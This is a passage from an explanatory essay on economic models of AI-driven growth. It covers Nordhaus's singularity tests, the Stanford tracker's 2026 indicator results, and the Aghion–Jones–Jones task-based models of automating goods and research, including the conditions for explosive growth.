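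Free online services posed another problem because national accounts value goods at their prices, and these services have none. Nordhaus valued them by the time people spend on them. He assumed that 245 million American adults were online for 1.5 hours a day, that a third of this was personal use, and that each hour was worth $18 and replaced an activity worth half as much. He put the total at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of GDP. Spread over the twenty years from 1995, this would add 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Here too his inputs give a larger result than he reported, since half an hour a day at a net value of $9 an hour for 245 million people comes to about $400 billion a year, which would add roughly 0.1 points a year to growth.

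With both sums corrected, the statistics could be missing up to about 0.35 percentage points of growth a year. That is large relative to recorded productivity growth of 1.0%, and it undermines Nordhaus's remark that mismeasurement explains little of the productivity slowdown. It gives much less support to the singularity claim. Productivity growth of 1.35% a year would still be far below 20%, and only a growing error could hide an acceleration. Earlier statistics also missed some benefits of new technology. Nordhaus cited the economist Robert Gordon, who argued that the unrecorded benefits of inventions such as indoor plumbing, anesthetics and antibiotics were far greater than those of information technology. If Gordon is right, correcting the figures for every period would make the slowdown look worse.

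Nordhaus refused to go further and count all the benefit people get from a product beyond its price, because he thought such a measure has no natural starting point. The benefit of water, for example, is infinite if the alternative is no water at all, but much smaller if the alternative is the supply people had in the 1700s.

The mismeasurement test Nordhaus added in 2017 avoids these valuations. If computers and software were improving much faster than the statistics record, the industries that use them would appear to become more productive for no visible reason. He looked for this effect in detailed industry data for 1987–2014. Productivity in computers and electronics grew 8% a year, but he found no general acceleration elsewhere. The industries where productivity growth sped up most included data processing, a heavy user of information technology, but also fishing.

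### Would a singularity give warning in past data?

A commenter in an online thread on Nordhaus's paper objected to the whole approach. The commenter argued that a singularity begins when machines become able to improve their own intelligence, so economic data from before that point could not contain any sign of it, and data from afterwards would come too late to be a forecast.

This is a sound objection to using the tests against Good's intelligence explosion. It is much weaker when the tests are applied to the process Nordhaus modelled, in which substitution proceeds gradually and capital's share climbs for half a century before growth reaches 20%. A process that slow would show up in the data, so negative results count against it. They provide little evidence about a technology that gains the ability to do a researcher's job within a year. Nordhaus partly conceded this in 2017, when he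 wrote that truly superintelligent machines would take over the work of automating tasks and do it faster than people could invent new tasks.

When the journal article came out in 2021, readers debated the tests on another forum. One thought that slow productivity and wage growth counted against a singularity soon, while the trends in capital's share and information capital were compatible with one, but only after a century or more. The reader put the probability of a singularity by 2100 at under 50%, based only on economic arguments like these, and added that even a singularity a hundred years away would be one of the most important facts about the future. The reader did not consider Nordhaus's method inherently more trustworthy than simple extrapolation of long-run growth, because it uses a small amount of recent data and strong assumptions about how technology works.

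The capital-output test has a different weakness, because the ratio of capital to output may fall rather than rise as a singularity approaches. Machines might multiply before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio at first. But in an economy whose growth comes from accumulating capital, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more, so the ratio would fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab excluded the test from its own list for this reason.

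Whether the capital-output ratio falls in Nordhaus's model depends on the measure of capital. In the example with σ at 1.25, capital measured by what it cost to build shrinks relative to output from the first year. Effective capital, which is measured by the work it can do, grows about 8% a year faster than output at the start. It continues to grow about that much faster for forty years, and then the ratio levels off as output becomes proportional to effective capital. The official figures Nordhaus used adjust for quality, so they are closer to the second measure, and they show a falling ratio where his model predicts a steep early rise. His negative result therefore stands, but he was mistaken to expect the rise to keep accelerating.

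### The scoreboard in 2026

The Stanford lab's Transformation Tracker comes closest to the running scoreboard Nordhaus proposed. Its research team is Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the lab; Connacher Murphy; and Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the survey of growth models. The tracker follows twelve US indicators and keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It omits the capital-output ratio, and it also leaves out the elasticity of substitution and unmeasured productivity because nobody produces timely and consistent estimates of those two.

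The additions include output growth, energy use, electricity generation and real interest rates, which should rise if people expect to be much richer. Two more indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up as income for capital across the whole supply chain. If that figure reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making machines with no human labor at any stage. This measure is closer to Nordhaus's mechanism than the economy-wide capital share is, because his acceleration depends on information capital producing more of itself.

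The tracker applies one statistical rule to every indicator:

1. Fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimate how long deviations from the trend tend to last.
2. Simulate many possible paths for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the trend went flat in 2010.
3. Compare the latest one-year average with the simulated values. A result in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of transformation, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, and one in the bottom 20% as contradictory evidence. Everything in between is neutral.

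On July 1, 2026, the results were as follows.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labor productivity and energy consumption; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and its highest value in any sector |

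The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a research note last updated on August 10, lists seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong for May. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation. Real interest rates had still been neutral in the June version of *Tracking the economic singularity*.

Six of the twelve indicators are rated mild or above, which is more than chance would produce. If every trend had gone flat in 2010, about one indicator in five, or two or three of the twelve, would still reach that level by luck. But several indicators overlap, and the rule is designed to give credit for old trends that continue. Capital's share is rated strong because it has kept rising as it did before 2019, and the rule doesn't require a change since AI systems spread. Information equipment is rated mild because its share of business equipment has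 returned to a level last seen in the early 2000s, when no singularity followed.

Overall, as Nordhaus found in 2015, capital and especially information capital take a growing share, while output and productivity grow at ordinary rates. The supply-chain measure for electronics is flat or slightly falling, so the tracker shows no sign that machines are taking over the production of machines.

US output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the rate at which output per person has grown since the late nineteenth century. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), using the same bureau's data, reported annualized growth of 3.6% for the third quarter alone, but quarterly rates vary widely. Manufacturing productivity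 rose only 0.3%.

Labor costs per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the same quarter. Labor's share of business income equals these costs divided by the price of output, so the share shrank unless prices fell at least as fast. One quarter is weak evidence, but the direction matches the long rise in capital's share.

Substitution may show up in parts of the labor market before it shows up in national totals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also tracks employment at 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, total employment has grown 1.1% a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and risen 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks over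 to AI, and is not correlated with how much they use it as a collaborator.

One would expect this if AI were a close substitute for some workers and not for others, a difference that a single σ for the whole economy doesn't capture. Young workers made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, too few to move national wages or income shares by much. Economists also disagree about the cause. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged the use of AI. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work.

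## Automating the production of goods: the Aghion–Jones–Jones model

Nordhaus's model has one elasticity of substitution (σ) for the whole economy, so it cannot represent a technology that completely replaces workers in some jobs and does not affect others. A task-based model can, because it divides production into many tasks, each of which people do until machines take it over. Aghion and colleagues used such a model to treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. They asked how two centuries of automation could have left growth and income shares as steady as Kaldor found them, and what would happen if nearly all tasks were automated.

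### Zeira's model

In *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), Joseph Zeira built an early task-based model to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. A firm in the model buys a machine only if wages are high enough to make the machine cheaper than a worker. High-wage countries therefore automate more, and Zeira found that this greatly amplifies productivity differences between countries.

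In the simplified version that Aghion and colleagues adopted, one unit of a task takes one worker or, after automation, one machine. Output is the product of all the task quantities, each raised to a power that measures the task's importance. The powers add up to one. With ten equally important tasks, three of them automated, output is (apart from a constant)

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7.

This is a Cobb-Douglas function in which the exponent on capital, α, is both the fraction of tasks that machines do and capital's share of income. If machines go from doing three of the ten tasks to five, the capital share rises from 30% to 50%.

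Automation also makes growth permanently faster. When technology (A) improves by 1%, output rises by 1%. People save a constant fraction of the extra output, so capital eventually rises by 1% too, which adds another α percent to output, and so on. The rounds 1 + α + α² + … add up to 1/(1 − α). If A grows at rate g, output per worker therefore grows at

g/(1 − α).

With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% a year when machines do a third of the work, 2% when they do half and 10% when they do nine tenths. When they do 95%, growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

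Both predictions conflict with Kaldor's facts, since machines took over a great deal of work in the twentieth century. Zeira later acknowledged part of the problem in *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira 2018), which lists as a shortcoming of the 1998 model that labor's share of income goes to zero in the long run.

### New tasks

Growth and income shares could stay steady if people invented new work as fast as machines took over the old. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2018) models an economy in which researchers can either automate existing tasks or create new ones for people to do. Under some conditions the balance corrects itself, because automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which weakens the incentive to automate further and strengthens the incentive to create new tasks.

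The correction may be slow. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo found in industry data that over the previous three decades automation had displaced workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks had done less to bring labor back.

Nakamura and Zeira also repaired the 1998 model by introducing new tasks, but theirs add to the old tasks, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo's replace them. Firms then take up a new task only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is above one, because below one every task is essential and another only adds to the work needed for production.

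### Complementary tasks

Aghion and colleagues fitted the historical facts without any new tasks. They kept a fixed list and changed how the tasks combine. In Zeira's model σ between tasks is exactly one. In theirs it is below one, which makes the scarcest tasks weak links. If X is the quantity of each task, output is

Y = A × (average of X^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

The 2019 version by Aghion and colleagues misprints the condition as ρ > 0, which would reverse several of the results. Charles Jones has corrected the error in the copy on his website.

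Machines do a fraction β of the tasks. Spread evenly, K machines supply K/β to each automated task, and L workers supply L/(1−β) to each of the others. Output is then

Y = A × [β(K/β)^ρ + (1−β)(L/(1−β))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

or, collecting terms,

Y = A × [β^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With ρ at −1, which makes σ one half, and A fixed at one, this simplifies to

Y = 1 / [β²/K + (1−β)²/L].

The table applies this formula to an economy with 100 workers.

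| | Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Capital share | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 400 | 320 | 20% | 2.56 |
| Machines take over more tasks | 60% | 400 | 400 | 36% | 2.56 |
| The number of machines then doubles | 60% | 800 | 488 | 22% | 3.81 |

Automation by itself raises output by a quarter, but the owners of the machines collect the whole gain and pay stays level. This result for pay depends on the numbers chosen, since pay would rise with more machines per worker and fall with fewer. When the owners build more machines, automated products become so plentiful that buyers spend a smaller share of their money on them. The capital share falls almost to its original level, and pay rises by half.

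The capital share therefore depends on a race between automation and capital accumulation. With ρ at −1, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share is

(β/(1−β))² ÷ (K/L).

In the Aghion–Jones–Jones model, more automation raises capital's share of income, and more machines per worker lower it. The second effect is Baumol's cost disease, with automation making some sectors improve faster than others.

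Automation also needs enough capital to be worthwhile. It raises output only while each automated task has more machines than each remaining task has workers. With 400 machines and 100 workers, this holds until machines do 80% of tasks. Automating more than that would spread the machines too thinly and reduce output.

### Why automation acts like better workers

The formula can also be read as giving each machine a weight of 1/β² and each worker a weight of 1/(1−β)². When automation goes from 50% to 60% of tasks, a machine's weight falls from 4 to about 2.8 and a worker's rises from 4 to 6.25, because the existing machines have to cover more tasks while the workers concentrate on fewer. Automation thus augments labor and dilutes capital. This surprised Aghion and colleagues, who had expected automation to augment capital because it gives machines more to do. It would augment capital if σ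 were above one.

The Aghion–Jones–Jones model and Nordhaus's can give opposite results at the same elasticity, σ. In Nordhaus's model, all progress makes machines better at what they already do, so when σ is one half, labor remains the bottleneck and growth per worker falls toward zero. In the Aghion–Jones–Jones model, automation relieves that bottleneck by moving tasks from workers to machines.

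Growth theorists had long needed progress of this kind, because a theorem Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 implies that steady growth with constant income shares requires technical progress that can be written as making labor more effective. Taken literally, this means that workers keep getting faster while their machines never change. In *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, Trammell (2023) called this picture absurd and praised the model for replacing it with a believable one. Trammell was reviewing the chapter for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research.

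### Steady growth with almost everything automated

If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks every year, they do half of all tasks after 69 years, 90% after 230 and 99% after 460, but never quite reach 100%. Because a worker's weight is 1/(1−β)², the effective workforce grows 2% a year even though the number of workers is constant. A machine's weight falls toward one. In the long run, the economy therefore behaves like the standard growth model, and output, capital and wages all grow 2% a year. For other values of σ, Aghion and colleagues give the growth rate as the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by 1 − σ.

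The capital share depends on saving. Suppose the economy invests 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. For capital to grow 2% a year, investment must equal 7% of the capital stock, so capital must be worth three years of output, close to the American figure. With ρ at −1, the capital share is β² divided by the capital–output ratio, or β²/3, which approaches one third as β approaches one.

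| Year | Tasks automated | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 200 | 86% | 25% |
| 300 | 95% | 30% |
| Limit | 100% | 33% |

After 300 years, people do 5% of the tasks and earn 70% of the income, so buyers spend more than forty times as much on the average human task as on the average automated one. Aghion and colleagues simulated a similar case for 500 years, starting with no automation. Growth likewise settled at 2%, and the capital share at around one third.

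Their equations imply that, along this path, spending on a task drops sharply when machines take it over, but its share of GDP then slowly rises, because the number of machines grows only as fast as output while the machines have to cover more and more tasks. This contradicts their claim that the sectors automated early, such as agriculture, keep shrinking as a share of GDP. A continuing decline like agriculture's requires machines that also get better.

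The steady path rules out such improvement. If A also rose 1% a year, growth would approach 3%, but the capital share would drift toward zero, because better machines affect spending the same way more machines do. Aghion and colleagues thought it too extreme to assume no other progress, pointing out that farmers went from plows to tractors to combine harvesters. Later measurements support their view. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) attribute most past productivity growth in key US sectors to improvements in capital.

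Automation must also not go too fast. The next table keeps the same saving and depreciation rates and varies the pace.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 4% | 43% |
| 4% | 8% | 62% |
| 8% or more | 16% | 100% |

When the effective workforce grows at 8% a year, machines become the scarce input. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the AK economy, and growth equals the 21% saving rate minus 5% depreciation. The resulting 16% growth is below Nordhaus's threshold, even in this extreme case.

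### Acceleration without a rising capital share

Aghion and colleagues then let technology improve by 2% a year and chose the pace of automation that would keep the capital share constant. When ρ is −1, the ratio of automated to human tasks must double each time the number of machines per worker quadruples. They called this a knife-edge condition because nothing in the model makes automation follow that path.

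They expected a constant capital share to go with steady or falling growth, but growth kept rising. Along this path,

growth of output = growth of A + β × growth of capital.

If capital grows about as fast as output, growth is roughly 2% divided by 1 − β. That gives 2.5% a year when machines do a fifth of the tasks, 4% when they do half and 5% when they do 60%. In the simulation, automation stops after 150 years. After that, the equations imply that growth falls back toward 2% and the capital share shrinks.

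If automation continued instead, growth would rise without limit (a Type I growth explosion), while workers kept the same share of income. Keeping the capital share constant as β approaches one requires output per machine to rise in proportion to A, so each machine produces enough to build more and more new machines.

This weakens one of the two tests that Nordhaus thought most useful. A rising capital share need not mean that growth is about to accelerate, since the share rises for centuries on the steady path while growth stays near 2%. A constant share doesn't rule out acceleration either. If tasks are complements, the increase in the US capital share is therefore weak evidence of transformation by itself, although the Stanford tracker rates it as strong. Tests of output and productivity growth don't have this problem, but they detect an acceleration only once it has begun.

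The model also offers another explanation for why the capital share and the capital-output ratio rise together in Piketty's data. In an ordinary constant-elasticity function, this pattern implies that σ is above one, which Piketty accepted. Trammell pointed out that automation can produce the same pattern with σ below one. For example, if β rises from 70% to 85% while capital rises from 3 to 3.5 years of output, the capital share rises from 16% to 21% with σ still at one half.

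Aghion and colleagues' last simulation alternates between thirty years of automation and thirty years without any, while A grows 0.4% a year. When automation pauses, growth drops at once, but the capital share falls slowly. At year 100 the economy has a high capital share and low growth, a combination they compared with the United States in recent years. They conceded that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that ends up higher instead of lower. Trammell thought the exercise added little, because switching automation on and off will naturally make the results alternate too. He regarded the gradual rise in the capital share in the simpler model as a strength that needed no correction.

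### Capital shares and robots

Because the model links automation to capital's share of income, Aghion and colleagues examined that share by industry. In US data since about 2000, it had risen in many industries, including agriculture, construction, chemicals, computers, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. The main exceptions were education, health and government, where it had been stable or had risen slightly since 1990. Capital's share in these three sectors had fallen sharply between 1950 and 1980, which the chapter does not explain.

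Carmakers provide the most direct check on whether automation raises the capital share, because they bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014. The next largest buyer, the computer and electronics industry, bought less than 12%. The capital share in transportation equipment rose considerably in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but fell in Italy and the United Kingdom after 1995. In 2014 the share ranged from about 20% in the United Kingdom to more than 50% in the United States, a gap that automation alone is unlikely to explain.

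Aghion and colleagues found little correlation across US industries between the increase in robots from 2004 to 2014 and the change in the capital share. They cited a more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covering 1993 to 2007, which also found no systematic relationship between robots and income shares, although robots seemed to raise labor productivity.

Trammell counted this as support for the model, since productivity rose with automation and the capital share did not. That reading is doubtful. In the model, the growing abundance of capital holds the capital share down by making machines cheaper for every industry at once. Among industries that face the same wages and machine prices, those that automate more should still have a larger increase in their capital share, so the missing correlation is a mild puzzle for the model. Aghion and colleagues reasonably suggested that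 robots were still a small part of production and that market power, the decline of unions and the growth of highly profitable "superstar" firms were changing income shares at the same time.

Benzell (2023), the Unjournal's other reviewer, questioned whether these figures measure capital's income at all. In *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, he argued that the share of profits has risen, and that physical capital's share may even have fallen. Statistics that combine the two would then show a rising "capital share" for reasons unrelated to the number of tasks machines do. He suspected that part of the measured profit is income from scarce inputs that complement automation, such as the "genius" in his own model.

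### Who saves

Benzell's main criticism was that Aghion and colleagues hold the saving rate constant in every version of the model. In models with overlapping generations, young people save out of their wages and spend the savings in retirement. Automation shifts income from young workers to older owners of capital, who spend it, so the economy may invest less. In work with other economists, Benzell had shown that this effect can outweigh the productivity gain and leave later generations poorer.

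In the steady-growth example, the limit on growth depends heavily on who saves. Suppose only workers save, and they save 31.5% of their wages, which is the same 21% of output when the capital share is one third. As automation nears completion, output per unit of capital in this example equals the capital share, α, so investment per unit of capital is 31.5% × α × (1 − α). This is largest when α is one half, at 7.9%. After 5% depreciation, capital can never grow faster than 2.9% a year, however fast automation proceeds, whereas with a fixed saving rate, faster automation could raise growth to 16%.

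Real economies fall between these cases, since owners of capital also save, and very rich owners save a great deal. But the comparison means that the growth rates in the pace table depend as much on who receives the income from automation as on the technology.

Benzell gave the chapter 80 out of 100 and Trammell gave it 92. Trammell also noted ten mistakes, five of which were already corrected on one author's website. He said that none overturned the main conclusions. Aghion and colleagues accepted all the reviewers' points in their reply.

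### The pace of automation

Trammell considered the steady-growth result a powerful argument that AI will bring only "more of the same" for the foreseeable future, because a reasonable account of past automation already allows machines to take over nearly everything without changing the growth trend. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Charles Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

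The model shows that extensive automation is compatible with 2% growth, but it cannot show that automation will continue at its historical pace with AI. Aghion and colleagues chose the pace of automation in each simulation rather than deriving it, and said they had no strong views on how to model the research that produces automation. If AI could do that research too, the pace would depend on how much AI the economy already had.

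## Automating research: when growth becomes explosive

Research also consists of tasks, and machines have been taking them over for decades. Aghion and colleagues gave examples from their own work, such as fetching data and solving equations, and from other sciences, such as sequencing genomes. They therefore put the task-based model into the idea production function and worked out what happens to growth when machines do some or all of the research.

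### Machines that help researchers

To isolate the effect, they assumed that machines work only in research. Goods need just workers and technology, so Y = A × L, where A is now the stock of ideas. If machines do a fraction b of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is one half,

new ideas per year = A^φ / [b²/K + (1−b)²/S],

where K is the number of machines, S the number of researchers and φ the research feedback parameter. As the economy accumulates machines, the first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero. Researchers become the bottleneck, and the equation approaches

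new ideas per year = A^φ × S/(1−b)².

Suppose machines go from doing 50% of research tasks to 60% and then take over no more. As with workers in the goods model, the effective number of researchers rises from 4S to 6.25S, or by 56%. If technology was growing 2% a year, its growth rate jumps to 3.1%. When φ is below one, the jump fades, because a larger stock of ideas takes more research to keep growing at the same rate. With φ at 0.5 and the number of researchers growing 1% a year, the growth rate gradually returns to 2%.

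Economists call this a level effect because it changes only the level of technology in the long run. The effect can still be large and take a long time to arrive. In this example, growth is still 2.4% after seventy years, and technology eventually becomes 2.4 times as advanced as it would have been without the extra automation. If φ is −2.1, the earlier estimate for the US economy, the eventual gain is only about 15%. If φ is one, as in Romer's model, and the number of researchers is constant, growth stays at 3.1% permanently.

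The result also depends on σ. If σ is one, a single step of automation raises growth permanently, even when φ is below one. With φ at zero and a population growing 1% a year, technology grows 2% a year when machines do half of the research, 2.5% when they do 60% and 5% when they do 80%. If σ is above one, researchers are not essential, and accumulating machines can make growth explode without further automation. That is one reason Aghion and colleagues regarded a σ below one as the natural assumption.

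### Continuous automation

If machines keep taking over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks, the effective number of researchers keeps growing. Its growth rate has two parts: gS, the growth in the number of researchers, and gC, the gain from concentrating them on fewer tasks. For growth of technology to stay constant, the difficulty of raising it, A^(1−φ), must grow at the same rate as this effective workforce. Technology therefore grows at

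(gC + gS)/(1−φ).

With σ at one half, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives a gC of 2%. If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows 1% a year, technology grows 6% a year, compared with 2% without automation. If the number of researchers stops growing, technology still grows 4% a year, whereas in Jones's 1995 model growth would eventually stop.

Lecture slides on the chapter by Aghion and colleagues give "maybe" as the answer to whether automation can replace population growth. In this version of the model, it cannot when φ is −2.1. The formula holds only if machines multiply faster than effective researchers, which is certain when φ is positive but not when it is negative. Putting −2.1 into the formula, with the other numbers as before, gives growth of about 1% a year. At that rate, machines accumulate too slowly to cover all the tasks assigned to them, so they become the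 bottleneck. Growth then settles at the population growth rate divided by 2.1, or just under 0.5%, however fast automation proceeds. That is higher than the 0.3% the economy would have without automation, but it still falls to zero if the population stops growing.

AI could also help researchers without replacing them. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) treated discovery as a search through combinations of existing knowledge. Thirty pieces of knowledge can be combined in more than a billion ways, and each additional piece doubles the number. An AI system that predicts which combinations are most promising could raise the rate of discovery. Agrawal and colleagues built this into a more general form of the idea production function used by Romer and Jones, with separate parameters for how much existing knowledge a researcher can draw on, how quickly good ideas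 run out and how easily researchers form teams.

In their model, AI speeds up growth during a transition, which is closer to the level effect above than to an explosion. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) still describe AI as a tool for better search rather than full automation, and they expect its benefits to differ greatly between fields. For example, biology has abundant data to search, while physics has few anomalies to explain.

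### Full automation of goods

An explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising. Aghion and colleagues distinguished Type I explosions, in which the growth rate stays finite on every date, from Type II explosions, in which output becomes infinite. They did so because writers on the singularity often predicted a date without making clear which type they meant. Aghion and colleagues read Kurzweil as predicting a Type I explosion and Vinge as apparently predicting a Type II.

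Their first example automates all production of goods. Output is then proportional to capital, Y = AK, and grows at

g + sA − δ,

where g is the growth rate of technology, and s and δ are again the rates of saving and depreciation. This is the same equation that Nordhaus's model approaches when σ is above one, but here it follows from full automation, even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other.

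An economy might save 21% of its output, lose 5% of its capital a year and start with capital worth three years of output. If technology improves 1% a year, output initially grows 3% a year. Growth reaches 10% after 70 years and 24% after 140. The explosion is Type I because technology improves at the same rate regardless of output.

Trammell pointed out that growth also rises without bound if technology comes from a constant number of human researchers who find new ideas ever harder to produce. Technology then improves more and more slowly but never stops, and every improvement makes machines reproduce faster. However, a Type I explosion of this kind can be too slow for anyone alive today to notice. With φ at −2.1 in the same economy, technology takes about 245 years to double, and growth takes roughly 1,600 years to pass Nordhaus's threshold of 20%.

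### Full automation of research

In the second example, people still make goods but machines do all the research. The number of new ideas per year is then K × A^φ. More technology raises output, and part of that output becomes research machines, which produce more technology.

If machines multiply exactly as fast as technology improves, K can be replaced by A (apart from a constant), which gives

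new ideas per year = A^(1+φ).

The growth rate of technology is then A^φ, which rises with A whenever φ is above zero. With a fixed number of human researchers, φ had to be above one for growth to accelerate. Replacing them with machines lowers this threshold because the number of machines grows with the economy.

The solution of this equation becomes infinite after

1/(φ × initial growth rate)

years. If technology starts out growing 2% a year and φ is 0.5, that is 1/(0.5 × 0.02), or 100 years.

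| Years from the start | Growth of technology and output | Output relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 75 | 8% | 16 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite |

Growth passes Nordhaus's threshold only ten years before the singularity. The singularity's date is very sensitive to φ. With growth starting at 2%, it is 500 years away if φ is 0.1, instead of 100.

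In practice, machines lag behind technology because people have to save to build them. If technology and capital both initially grow 2% a year and 5% of capital wears out annually, the explosion comes after about 145 years instead of 100. Aghion and colleagues proved that the lag cannot prevent it. They showed that technology eventually grows faster than capital and that both growth rates keep rising. If we ignore depreciation and constants, the product of the two growth rates is A^φ. Technology has the higher growth rate, so its rate must exceed A^(φ/2), which is enough for technology to become infinite on a finite date.

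If φ is zero, the growth rate stays constant, and if φ is negative, growth slows even though machines do all the research. When φ is −2.1, each doubling of technology in the simplified equation cuts its growth rate by about three quarters. Trammell and Korinek likewise concluded that automating research would speed up a transformation but might not produce one by itself.

### Partial automation

The third example is the most relevant to an economy in which people still do some of the work. Aghion and colleagues assumed Cobb-Douglas production of both goods and ideas, so σ is one:

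Y = A^η × K^α × L^(1−α)

new ideas per year = K^b × S^λ × A^φ.

Here α is the fraction of goods tasks that machines do, b is the fraction of research tasks they do, and η is the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1%. The numbers of workers and researchers are constant. Output becomes infinite on a finite date if

ηb / [(1−α)(1−φ)] is greater than one.

The condition describes a feedback loop. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by η percent. Some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again, until capital has risen by η/(1−α) percent. Each 1% of extra capital raises the flow of ideas by b percent and eventually raises technology by b/(1−φ) percent. Multiplying the two effects gives the gain from one trip around the loop. With α, b and φ all at one half and η at one, the gain is two, so a 1% improvement in technology leads to a further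 2%, then 4% and so on. Growth is steady if the gain is exactly one, and if it is below one, each round is smaller than the last and growth does not become explosive.

The second example is a special case in which people make all the goods (α = 0) and η and b are both one. The condition becomes 1/(1−φ) > 1, which is the same as φ > 0.

The table shows how much research machines must do for an explosion when η is one.

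| φ | Machines do 1/3 of goods tasks | 1/2 | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | over 33% | over 25% | over 15% | over 5% |
| 0 | over 67% | over 50% | over 30% | over 10% |
| −1 | impossible | impossible | over 60% | over 20% |
| −2.1 | impossible | impossible | over 93% | over 31% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with experience. Capital already earns a third or more of income, and computers and instruments do much of the work in many laboratories. If φ were 0.5 and tasks combined this way, growth should arguably be accelerating already. It isn't, so either φ is lower, σ is below one, or both.

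### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on φ comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues compared research effort with the progress it produced. They found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer chip density, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in every area they studied.

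Their estimate for the US economy as a whole puts 1−φ at about 3.1, which gives the figure of −2.1 for φ. If machines do all the research and η is one, the condition becomes 1/[3.1 × (1−α)] > 1, so α must exceed about 0.68, meaning that machines must also do more than two thirds of the work of producing goods. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, α is also capital's share of income, which was near 40% in Nordhaus's data. If it kept rising at the pace he measured after 2000, it would reach 68% in about sixty years. At today's share, even complete automation of research would give a gain of only about 0.5.

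The figure for chips implies a very different φ, roughly 0.8. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 15% more research effort than the one before. Discoveries get harder to find in both cases, but the two rates fall on opposite sides of the threshold in the second example. An economy-wide estimate may therefore be a poor guide to a single technology, such as AI systems.

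The economy-wide estimate is also open to dispute. The forum post *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that rising research effort on individual products does not show whether ideas are getting harder to find overall. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. If the number of product lines grows in proportion to the population, growth depends on research effort per line and can continue without that effort rising. On this view, machines that multiplied faster than people would raise research effort per line, and growth would speed up more easily than a φ of −2.1 suggests.

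The more important assumption is that σ equals one. When σ is below one, the tasks left to people are the bottleneck, so partial automation produces no explosion, whatever the value of φ. Only automating every task would produce one.

Some recent work finds very low thresholds under the same assumption. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. It acknowledges that Cobb-Douglas production rules out bottlenecks in the tasks only people can do, and that the boost from AI would trail off if there were such bottlenecks.

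### Automating both goods and research

Trammell drew a stronger conclusion from the third example than Aghion and colleagues did. As α approaches one, the denominator of the condition approaches zero. If machines do all the work in both goods and research, the gain therefore exceeds one for every value of φ, however quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model, general AI that could replace people in every task would always cause a Type II explosion. The chapter does not quite state this result, which Trammell thought could have been its main one.

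Automating both sectors rather than one makes a large difference in the economy from the first example, where technology initially grows 1% a year and φ is −2.1. With human researchers, growth took about 1,600 years to pass 20%. If machines do the research too, growth passes 20% in less than 80 years and becomes infinite after about a century. Automating research alone would not produce an explosion in this economy. The value of φ therefore matters a great deal while people still do part of the work, but after full automation it affects only how long the explosion takes.

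This conclusion holds even if σ is not one, because no human tasks remain to limit growth. But it requires machines to do every task and to keep improving at all of them, and the main objections to growth explosions concern those two requirements.

### An error in the proof

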